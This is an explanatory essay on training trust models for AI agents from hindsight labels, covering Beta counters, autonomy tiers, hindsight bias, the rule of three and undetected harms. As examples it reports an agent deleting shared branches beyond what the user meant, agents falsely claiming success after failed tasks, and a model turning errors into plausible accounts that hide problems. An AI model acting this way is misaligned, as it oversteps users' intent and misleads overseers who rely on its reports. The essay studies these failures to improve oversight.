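# Judging an AI agent's actions in hindsight to train a trust model

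## What is a trust model, and what does it learn from?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or make purchases on someone's behalf. A trust model estimates how likely each action the agent proposes is to cause harm, and this estimate is used to decide whether to let the action run, block it or ask a human. The trust model may be a classifier, a second language model or a plain table of counts. In each case, developers need examples of safe and harmful actions, and an obvious source is the agent's own history. They can let actions run, see what happens, and label as safe the ones that caused no known trouble. How reliable these labels are depends on exactly what they record.

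*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, describes a user who told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. Some exist only on the user's machine, while others are on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

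Before the server carries out that command, there are three possible decisions: allow, ask or block. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can write rules for all three, and the program checks them in the order deny, ask, allow, so that a broad prohibition overrides a narrow permission. Fixed rules can't anticipate every command, so an estimate of risk is useful for deciding the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes that decision.

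The decision to run a command, ask the user first or block it depends on the estimated probability of harm, p, and on how much worse the harm would be than an interruption. Suppose that asking takes one minute of the user's time, and that recovering from a wrongly deleted branch takes two working days, or 960 minutes. Running the command without asking then loses an average of 960p minutes, while asking loses one minute if the user always answers correctly. So the command should run unprompted only when p is below 1/960, about 0.1%. Blocking makes sense when p is so high that the user would almost certainly refuse. The figures are invented, but when harm is far worse than an interruption, the threshold will be low, and an error of half a percentage point in the estimate can reverse the decision.

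The estimate also has to concern the action in its context, not the command alone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a set of 156 short scenarios about when agents should check with their users. It contrasts two ways of following the same instruction to clean up a folder: moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, and deleting it permanently. Pochampally also distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. The branch deletion arguably calls for both, since the user never specified which branches to delete or approved a permanent loss.

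### Three sources of labels

A prior judgement is a verdict on an action before it runs. For example, a user sees a delete command and clicks "no", or a second model flags it. These judgements can label actions that never run, but they are opinions about what would happen. The three people who annotated DelegationBench's 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79 of them.

The developer assigns an outcome label after the action has run, based on what people or monitoring software noticed within a fixed observation window, such as a week. Nobody has to predict the outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) takes a similar approach to an agent's confidence. At each step the agent states a probability that the whole task will succeed, and the only label is whether it eventually did. The rationale is that long tasks allow many valid routes, so the correctness of a single step is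 poorly defined. But a task of that kind ends up either solved or not solved. Harm from a deleted branch has no such endpoint, because somebody has to look for the branch to discover that it is missing.

The third source is later review, in which a person or a model goes back over the record with more information or more time. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model re-grade coding sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of harm, from a reversible change in the user's own workspace (0), through deleted rows in a production database (7), to irreversible damage across a company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. These scores give much more information than a label of "no complaint received". But the model graded only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already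 flagged, so a harm that raised no flag would not have been graded.

Developers often mix these sources. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeager behaviour from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set combines prior judgements with later reviews. The sources can also contradict each other about a single action. The user might have refused the branch deletion, it might have been labelled "safe" after a week with no reported problems, and an engineer who read the log a month later might have found a colleague's unfinished work among the deleted branches.

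Two quantities describe what outcome labels miss. The harm rate, h, is the share of actions of a given kind that cause harm. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful actions whose harm someone notices and records against the action. Suppose an agent deletes shared branches on 1,000 occasions, with h at 2% and d at 50%. Twenty deletions cause harm, and someone records ten of them as harmful. The other 990 all receive the label "safe", 980 because they caused no harm and ten because nobody noticed the harm. Those ten are silent failures, in which the server reported success, no alarm went off and no one complained.

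A safe-in-hindsight label means only that the action either caused no harm or caused harm that nobody noticed and traced back to it before the observation window closed.

Calibration is the usual standard for a trust model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies: of 1,000 actions to which it gives a 2% risk, about 20 turn out harmful. If 60 do, the actual risk is three times what the model predicted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration for agents by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the actual success rate. It separately measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank successes above failures. A model that assigns 2% to every action, when 2% of actions are harmful, is perfectly calibrated but gives a file read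 the same score as a mass deletion. Calibration for single steps also doesn't establish the risk of a long run, because each step builds on the agent's earlier output and so errors are correlated (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*). The probabilities should match the frequency of actual harm, but a developer who checks them against outcome labels is comparing them with recorded harm, which is half as common in the branch example.

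### The simplest outcome-trained model

The simplest way to learn from outcomes is to count them. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes a way to do this for online marketplaces, where buyers need to judge sellers they have never met. The same method can be applied to agents with little change.

Let θ be the unknown probability that an action of some kind is safe. Before any evidence, treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible (a uniform prior). After r safe outcomes and s harmful ones, the plausibility of each value is proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^s, the probability of seeing that record if θ were the true rate. This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean is

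(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Statisticians call this a Beta-Bernoulli model, where a Bernoulli variable is one with two possible values. Seven good outcomes and one bad give a mean of 8/10, or 0.8. Two hundred actions labelled safe, with none labelled harmful, give 201/202, or about 99.5%. One good outcome in two and 100 in 200 both give a mean of 0.5, but the second record gives a much narrower curve, and so a much more precise estimate of θ.

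An estimated safety of 99.5% leaves an estimated risk of 0.5%, about five times the threshold of 1/960 in the example above. The agent would need 959 clean deletions in a row before the counter let it delete branches unprompted. The estimate is also sensitive to single events. Adding one recorded harm to the 200 safe labels nearly doubles the estimated risk, from 1/202 to 2/203. If that harm goes unnoticed and is counted as a success, the estimated risk instead falls slightly, to 1/203.

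Behaviour changes, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.98, the effective count never exceeds 50, and the score for a record with no negative feedback levels off at 51/52, or about 98%. They also allow feedback on valuable transactions to carry more weight, so that a string of trivial successes can't dominate the score. They give the example of an attempt to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, in which two of the fraudsters had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. An agent's score can mislead in the same way even if the agent has no intent to deceive, because hundreds of harmless file reads are weak evidence about its first mass deletion. Jøsang and Ismail also note that negative feedback is hard to elicit, which here means that d is below 1.

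*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) applies the same update to an agent's skills, with separate counts for each skill in each type of situation. By default, it retires a skill once failures dominate and the skill's estimated success rate is below 45%. More elaborate models, such as an approval gateway built on a Gaussian process, can also use evidence about one action to update the estimate for similar ones. The formula in *Bayesian-Agent* takes verified outcomes, which come from a grader or a check on the output. If safe-in-hindsight labels are used instead, r counts the actions that nobody complained about, and the counter estimates how often an action draws no complaint.

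### From outcomes to permissions

A trust model starts to matter when its estimates change what the agent may do. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, an Amazon Web Services post (undated, online in August 2026), describes a full design for this. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%), and it places the agent in one of four tiers.

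| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a human approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with audit only after the fact |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. Promotion is slow because the agent's score has to stay above the promotion threshold for the entire window, and that threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier. For example, an agent enters T3 at 76 but stays there until its score falls to 71. This gap keeps agents from moving back and forth between tiers. Demotion is immediate if safety drops below a separate minimum or if the system detects an injection, which is an attempt to hijack the agent with planted instructions.

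An agent that scores 60 on safety and 95 on everything else has a weighted score of 88, which would put it well within T3 if there were no separate floor for safety. Rabanser and colleagues go further and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an average hides the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

AWS's system uses more than outcomes, scoring eight signals after each tool call, including human overrides and needless retries. Operators' refusals cap the safety score, so a 30% rejection rate limits it to 70. The system also adds honeypots to a small share of the traffic, which are synthetic cases where the designers already know the correct sequence of tool calls. Honeypots matter because they are the only cases in live operation where knowing the correct answer doesn't depend on somebody noticing a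 problem.

A trust score based on an agent's last 50 actions can miss harm from ordinary actions. If the agent deletes a colleague's branch and the checks before execution allow the command, the server reports success, the agent has nothing to retry, and no operator steps in. The deletion may well raise the agent's score, and after 50 more actions it no longer counts toward the score. Fifty actions can also be too few to reveal rare harms. An agent that does damage in 1% of its actions has about a 60% chance of completing 50 without any.

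Scoring the agent as a whole also creates a problem at its first promotion. An agent in T1 can only read and list, so there is no evidence about how it writes when it is promoted and allowed to write. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) instead assigns trust to each skill, so a sales agent can assess leads with full autonomy while its contract negotiations remain unsent drafts. It doesn't specify how outcomes should move a skill from one level to another. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) promotes each skill partly on how rarely humans correct it, but acknowledges that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. AWS's cap on the safety score has the same weakness. These criticisms of AWS's approach are based only on its design, because AWS offers it as a pattern for customers to build on its products and reports no results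 from running it.

### How a label can depart from the truth

The general problem predates AI agents. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines algorithms that support human decisions in areas such as bail, lending and child welfare. It distinguishes the outcome people care about, Y*, from the proxy in the data, Y. In a bail decision, for example, Y* is reoffending and Y is re-arrest, which is what court records show. For a trust model, Y* is whether the deletion did harm and Y is whether the log shows any. The decision to allow or block the deletion affects both, because it changes what happens and what can be observed.

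Using the proxy Y as the label assumes a particular relationship between Y and Y*, even if the developer never states it. The developer can't test that assumption on held-out data, because the data doesn't include Y*. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, taken from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which the developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be worrying about it. For example, a trust model that perfectly predicted recorded harm would still approve every harmful action that nobody was going to notice.

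Guerdan and colleagues name five biases: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. For an agent's actions, the label can go wrong in these ways:

- The action was dangerous and the agent got lucky. It deleted shared branches without checking who used them, and nobody did. Whether "safe" is even an error here depends on whether Y* means harm or the risk of harm.
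- Someone lost work and never reported it, or never connected the loss to the agent. This is measurement error in the plainest sense.
- The harm came to light after the observation window had closed. Guerdan and colleagues exclude settings that unfold over time, so their five biases don't cover delay.
- An operator restored the branches before anyone missed them. The quiet that followed reflects the rollback as well as the deletion, which is close to an intervention effect.
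- The command never ran, because the trust model blocked it or the user refused, and so it has no outcome at all. These are selective labels. Selection bias makes them worse if some kinds of action get blocked more than others, and confounding does so if whoever blocked them knew something that the log leaves out.

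## Does a harmless outcome show that the action was safe?

Even if someone noticed every harm immediately, so that every outcome label correctly described what happened, luck and small samples would still affect a trust model trained on those labels. An agent that deletes a shared branch without checking who uses it may cause no harm only because the branch happened to be abandoned.

Calling that deletion "safe" can mean that no harm followed, or that the risk was acceptable given what the agent knew at the time. The unchecked deletion was safe only in the first sense. If the agent had first asked every colleague, and one of them had forgotten that she needed the branch, the deletion would have been an acceptable risk even though it caused harm. Outcome labels record whether harm followed, but training a trust model requires an estimate of the risk.

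Decision analysts treat the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. One harmless result is weak evidence about the odds. Suppose an action's risk of harm is either 0.1% or 10%, and both are equally likely at first. A harmless run has a 99.9% chance if the risk is low and a 90% chance if it is high, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the high risk only from 50% to 47%. A harmful run would instead raise it to 99%. After 50 harmless runs in a row, it would fall to about 0.5%.

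### The case for learning from outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an action was safe, but many outcomes can measure a harm rate very well. If k of n comparable actions do harm, k/n is an unbiased estimate of the true harm rate h, meaning that it is right on average. Its typical error is √(h(1 − h)/n), which is about 0.4 percentage points for 1,000 deletions with a true harm rate of 2%.

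Unlike prior judgements, outcomes also don't depend on how an action looks. An agent might write "this branch is unused" above its delete command, and a reviewer might believe it, but the comment doesn't affect whether a colleague's work disappears.

It follows that the label "safe" on a lucky action needn't be an error in the training data. Take 100 deletions that look identical to the trust model, ten of which did harm. If the model gives all of them the same risk p, and training minimises squared error, the total error is

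10(1 − p)² + 90p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.1. The model learns a 10% risk even though every individual label says either 0 or 1. The 90 "safe" labels would mislead it only if it treated each one as proof that the deletion had been a good idea. So with perfect detection and plenty of comparable actions, outcome labels are about as good as training data gets.

Baron and Hershey also accept this use of outcomes. They point out that someone who doesn't know how many red cards a deck contains can learn about it by drawing cards, but that this helps only within a sequence of similar decisions.

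### How people misread single outcomes

When people review actions one at a time, they tend to give the outcome far more weight than a single observation deserves. This bias affects any label assigned in a later review, because the reviewer usually knows the outcome.

The classic evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, a different one for each group, so most of these reports were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been in light of the account. Among English-speaking students, those with no report put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while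 those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Hebrew-speaking students who had read that the British won rated the importance of one detail, that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks, at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who had read that the Gurkas won. A reviewer reading an agent's log could similarly overlook a missing check because no harm followed.

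Telling people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. He allowed that some updating can be legitimate when events recur. A judge who had seen four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, could properly raise their estimate of the Gurkas' chances after a third victory.

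Replications of this work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the version that tells participants to ignore the outcome. With 890 people, they found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications. The atlas also lists two failures, though their descriptions are so similar that they may be the same study. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), used the same version with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), however, reports that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. But Blank and colleagues (2026),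 in a passage that Rubin quotes on his blog, conclude that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. It seems safest to treat hindsight bias as a real risk when reviewing logs, without assuming in advance how large it will be.

Unlike hindsight bias, which changes how probable an outcome seems, outcome bias changes how good the decision seems, even when the probabilities are known. The evidence for outcome bias is also firmer. Baron and Hershey isolated it by giving people all the information that the decision maker had. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived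 and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias.

People judging a medical case may suspect that the physician knew something they don't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

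In their last experiment, students had better evidence than the outcome for judging a classmate's decisions. They imagined the classmate betting on red cards for both of them, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. The classmate always switched decks, which was a better choice after a loss than after a win, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to leave it and a red card is a reason to stay. Even so, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide after two wins, and only one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

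*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. The 44 people who thought that outcomes should not count also showed the bias. Neither this study nor the original had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from success making the decision look better and how much from failure making it look worse. The first effect is the one that matters for safe-in-hindsight labels.

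Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can use the result as a clue. This reason for using outcomes is weaker for AI agents, because a complete log contains the files the agent read and the commands it ran. A reviewer with that log can check directly whether the agent looked for other users of the branch.

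### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in harm but by chance did not, such as when an agent deletes a branch without checking it and the branch turns out to be abandoned. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and then feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling from the calculated statistical risk. In one of their experiments, participants received data on failures, and only some also read a paragraph about near misses (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008, electronic companion).

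A follow-up study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), uses hazards such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and make riskier choices. Escaping one hurricane is slight evidence of a lower risk, much like the drop from 50% to 47% above, and it is a mistake to treat it as strong evidence.

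A trust model that counts outcomes gives a near miss the same credit as a careful success. NASA has had this problem with pass/fail records of rocket launches. According to *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure. The study recommends adding near-miss data to reliability estimates. For an agent, this could mean recording whether it deleted a branch containing unmerged work without asking, regardless of the outcome. Such events should be more common than actual harm, so they provide evidence sooner. But someone has to decide what counts as a near miss, and outcome labels were supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

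### How many harmless outcomes are enough?

A long run of harmless outcomes does put a limit on the harm rate. If each action does harm with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that n actions all pass without harm is (1 − h)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of h at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − h)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, and so

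h ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true harm rate were above the bound, a record with no harm would occur less than 5% of the time.

Ten uneventful database deletions are therefore compatible with a harm rate of up to 26%. (The exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/10). The approximation gives 30% because h isn't small here.) Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless deletions, or just over four years at 20 deletions a day. The table compares the bound with the Beta-Bernoulli counter's estimate, which is 1/(n + 2) after n actions without harm.

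| Harmless actions in a row | Counter's estimate of h | 95% upper bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

For long records, the bound is about three times the counter's estimate. If the threshold for running a deletion unprompted is 1/960, the counter's estimate falls to it after 959 clean deletions, while the bound takes about 2,900. A developer who wants to minimise average losses should use the counter's estimate, provided its prior is reasonable. The bound suits a developer who needs to rule out a high harm rate.

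The rule of three shouldn't be the only input to a trust model, because nobody starts from ignorance. Engineers know that deleting a temporary file is nearly harmless, and they don't need 30,000 examples to be confident of it. But that confidence comes from what they know about temporary files. If they believe the risk is 1 in 10,000 and then watch ten deletions go well, those deletions add almost nothing to their confidence.

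A single harm in the record raises the rule's bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need roughly 47,000 deletions to get back to 1 in 10,000. The rule also holds only if the actions are independent. If one script deletes 1,000 branches in a night using the same pattern, a mistake in the pattern could affect all of them, so the record is closer to one observation than to 1,000.

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, estimated how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death just to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would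 need 300 years. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and hundreds of billions for some comparisons. They calculated that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years, even under aggressive assumptions about testing. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

AI agents perform common actions often enough for a developer to collect the number of outcomes needed to set a low upper bound on the rate of harm. An agent platform might record 30,000 file edits in a day. Production database deletions are much rarer, so collecting enough outcomes is difficult, as it is with cars, yet these are the actions for which a developer most needs a low bound.

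### Which actions belong in the same record?

Combining different kinds of action gives a larger sample, but it can hide the risk of the rarer kinds. Suppose an agent reads 990 files without harm and deletes ten databases, one of which turns out to have been in use. Its overall record is 999 harmless actions out of 1,000, or 99.9%. But one deletion in ten did harm, and with so few deletions the 95% upper bound on their harm rate is 39%. The overall figure is correct only for that mix of work. If half of the agent's next 1,000 actions are deletions and the harm rate for each kind of action stays the same, about 50 of them will do harm.

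Keeping separate records for each kind of action solves this problem but leaves little data in each record. The risk of deleting a database depends on whether it is a test or production database and whether it has a recent backup. Ten deletions split evenly among those four combinations leave two or three in each, and three harmless deletions are compatible with a harm rate of up to 63%. Models that also use evidence from similar actions are a compromise, but they need some measure of similarity.

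Appearances can't change an action's outcome, but they do affect which outcomes are counted together, because people group actions by how they looked beforehand. A dangerous deletion that resembles routine cleanup will be judged by routine cleanup's good record. No amount of outcome data fixes this if the log omits the feature that made the deletion dangerous.

#### Severity

A harm rate counts all harms equally, so a record can give an accurate rate and still lead to a badly wrong estimate of the expected damage. For example, a kind of action might cause a ten-minute nuisance once in 100 runs and destroy 100,000 minutes of work, about 200 working days, once in 10,000. On average, the nuisances waste 0.1 minutes per action and the disasters waste 10 minutes. A record of 1,000 actions will contain about ten nuisances, but there is a 90% chance that it will contain no disaster. Without one,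 the developer would estimate the average loss at about 0.1 minutes per action when it is really 10.1. Severe harms therefore need their own rate and upper bound, and 1,000 actions without a disaster only lower that bound to 0.3%.

When severe events are rare, counting milder ones can help. Bishop (2016), in a mailing-list thread titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested measuring crashes rather than deaths. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than others. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance in a year. He argued that seat belts and air bags already stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars would still have them. The equivalent for agents would be to use minor data losses as a guide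 to major ones, assuming backups and access limits keep working as before. If an agent gains permission to delete the backups too, its record of minor losses is no longer a good guide to major ones.

#### Changes in the model or its environment

The rule of three assumes that h stays the same throughout the record. Thomas (2016), replying to Bishop, added that the million-mile figure holds only under the same range and frequency of conditions that the human drivers face. An agent's conditions often change. A repository that had one user in March may have 50 in June, and a command that was harmless on a private copy may then delete other people's work. A new version of the underlying model can also choose different commands in the same situation, so the old version's clean record is at best indirect evidence about the new one.

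Developers can give old outcomes less weight, but this limits how low a harm rate they can demonstrate from the record. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor of 0.98 caps the effective count at 50, so the upper bound on the harm rate can't fall below about 6%, however many harmless actions the agent completes. Restarting the record with each new model has a similar effect. An agent that makes 20 deletions a day and gets a new model every 90 days accumulates at most 1,800 deletions per model, which is enough for a bound of about 0.17% but far too few for 1 in 10,000.

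## How do unnoticed harms distort the labels?

The estimates and bounds so far assume that someone notices every harm. In practice, some harms go unrecorded, and the actions that caused them enter the training data as safe. Some harms are much easier to notice than others, so this can distort how the trust model ranks actions. If people missed the same share of harms for every kind of action, all the recorded harm rates would be too low by the same factor, and the model would still rank the actions correctly.

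Take n actions of one kind, with harm rate h and detection rate d. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, meaning that nobody records a harmless action as harmful. Then hn actions do harm and people record dhn of them, so the recorded harm rate is

d × h.

The remaining n − dhn actions get the label "safe". They include the (1 − d)hn actions whose harm nobody noticed, so the harm rate among actions labelled safe is

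h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

### Two kinds of action

Suppose an agent deletes files and changes permissions on shared folders. The owner of a wrongly deleted file will probably look for it. But if a permission change lets the whole company read a folder of salary data, nothing breaks, and the employees whose salaries are exposed have no reason to check the folder's settings. To use invented figures, suppose 2% of deletions cause harm and 90% of those harms are detected, while 6% of permission changes cause harm and 10% of those harms are detected. The table shows what happens in 10,000 actions of each kind.

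| | File deletions | Permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| Recorded as harmful | 180 (1.8%) | 60 (0.6%) |
| Labelled safe | 9,820 | 9,940 |
| Harmful among those labelled safe | 20 (0.2%) | 540 (5.4%) |

A trust model that learns from these labels will estimate the risk of harm at 1.8% for a deletion and 0.6% for a permission change. If the agent asks the user whenever the estimate is above 1%, it will ask about deletions and make permission changes without asking, although permission changes do harm three times as often. Held-out labels have the same detection gap, so testing against them won't reveal the mistake. The ranking of two kinds of action flips when their detection rates differ by a larger factor than their harm rates. Here the factors are nine for detection and three for harm.

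By the same arithmetic, a "safe" label lowers the chance that a deletion did harm from 2% to 0.2%, but for a permission change it lowers the chance only from 6% to 5.4%. An uneventful week is therefore good evidence that a deletion was harmless, but almost no evidence that a permission change was.

A more detailed trust model can make this problem worse. If its inputs also include which folder an action touches and how many people use that folder, it can learn that harms get recorded in busy folders but rarely in quiet ones. It will then give low risk estimates to actions in folders where nobody is looking for harm.

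False alarms add new errors without correcting the missed harms. If people wrongly blame the agent for 0.5% of its harmless actions, the recorded harm rate for permission changes rises from 0.6% to about 1.07%. That is closer to the true 6%, but for every 10,000 permission changes, 47 of the 107 recorded harms are now false, and the 540 missed harms are still labeled "safe".

### Why more labels don't help

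Suppose 1% of an agent's actions have a recorded harm. Perhaps 1% of them do harm and people notice all of it, or perhaps 10% do harm and people notice a tenth of it. Both give the same records, because the probability of k recorded harms in n actions is proportional to

(hd)^k × (1 − hd)^(n − k),

which depends only on the product of h and d. Yet none of the actions labelled safe did harm if the detection rate is 100%, while 9.1% of them did if it is 10%. The labels alone establish only that h is at least as large as the recorded rate.

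A developer might start by treating every value of h and every value of d as equally plausible, then collect enough data to know that the recorded rate is exactly 1%. They still couldn't rule out any harm rate from 1% to 100%. The plausibility of each value of h would be proportional to 1/h, because at higher harm rates a narrower range of detection rates would produce the recorded rate. The median estimate of h would be 10%, and the central 90% interval would run from 1.3% to 79%. More labels of the same kind wouldn't narrow that interval.

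A developer who ignores unnoticed harms will instead see the estimate become more precise as data accumulates. After 1,000 permission changes, the recorded harm rate is 0.6%, give or take about 0.5 percentage points. After a million, it is still 0.6%, but the margin is only 0.015 points. The true rate is 6%, which is outside both intervals, so the larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong number.

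If the developer knows d from some other source, such as a random audit, they can correct the rule of three by putting hd in place of h, which gives an upper bound of

h ≈ 3/(dn).

Each action counts as only d of an observation, where d is the detection rate. A thousand permission changes with no recorded harm would put the upper bound on the harm rate at 3%, compared with 0.3% under perfect detection. Showing that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 33,000 deletions or 300,000 permission changes with no recorded harm. Until the 29th such permission change in a row, the developer can't rule out at the 95% level that every one of them did harm. The bound also depends on how accurately d is known. If the detection rate for permission changes could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the bound after 1,000 changes with no recorded harm could be anywhere from 6% to 1.5%, and a cautious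 developer would use 6%.

### What makes an agent's harm silent

A harm counts against an action only if someone notices the damage, traces it to the agent and reports it to whoever keeps the labels. Agents make all three steps harder than they might seem. If each step succeeds half the time, only 12.5% of harms are recorded.

Harmful failures often produce no error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests agents on 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which an agent calls other software. In a silent API failure, the response looks successful but doesn't answer the request. For example, a file search might ignore the date filter and return current files along with old ones, and an agent clearing out old files would then delete both. When suspect results carried a warning, the agents' stated confidence fell and many of them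 mentioned the warning, but they still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. Telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. The paper measures wrong answers rather than harmful actions, but its results show that an agent can notice a problem and still treat the result as sound.

Automated tests catch only what their writers thought to check. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks and confirms 170 silent failures (about 17%), in which the standard checks missed security problems. The tasks came from two security-focused datasets, so the rate may well differ in ordinary coding work.

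*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies one personal-assistant system in daily use, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. In a review of 15 past incidents, those further checks had prevented none, though they could block 87% from happening again. This is roughly what one would expect if people write checks after something goes wrong. In some failures, the language model also turned an error into a fluent, plausible account for the user, which removed the only sign of a problem.

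Summary statistics can miss failures too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a study by Pandey of seven ways agents fail in production. No standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

#### False reports of success

Users often learn what an agent did from the agent itself, and its report can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database contains no such change. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, the final state of the database determines whether the agent succeeded. Agents designed to announce when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures, so labels based only on those announcements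 would identify about 24% of the failures. False success was more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed to be done after very little exploration. This is a problem for a developer who plans to automate the easy tasks first.

The usual remedy is to have a second language model read the record and judge whether the task succeeded. But the judges relied on the same confident wording, so adding one may raise d much less than the developer hopes. The agent's actions were more informative. A detector that used the sequence of API calls on AppWorld reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen false success above a genuine one 95% of the time.

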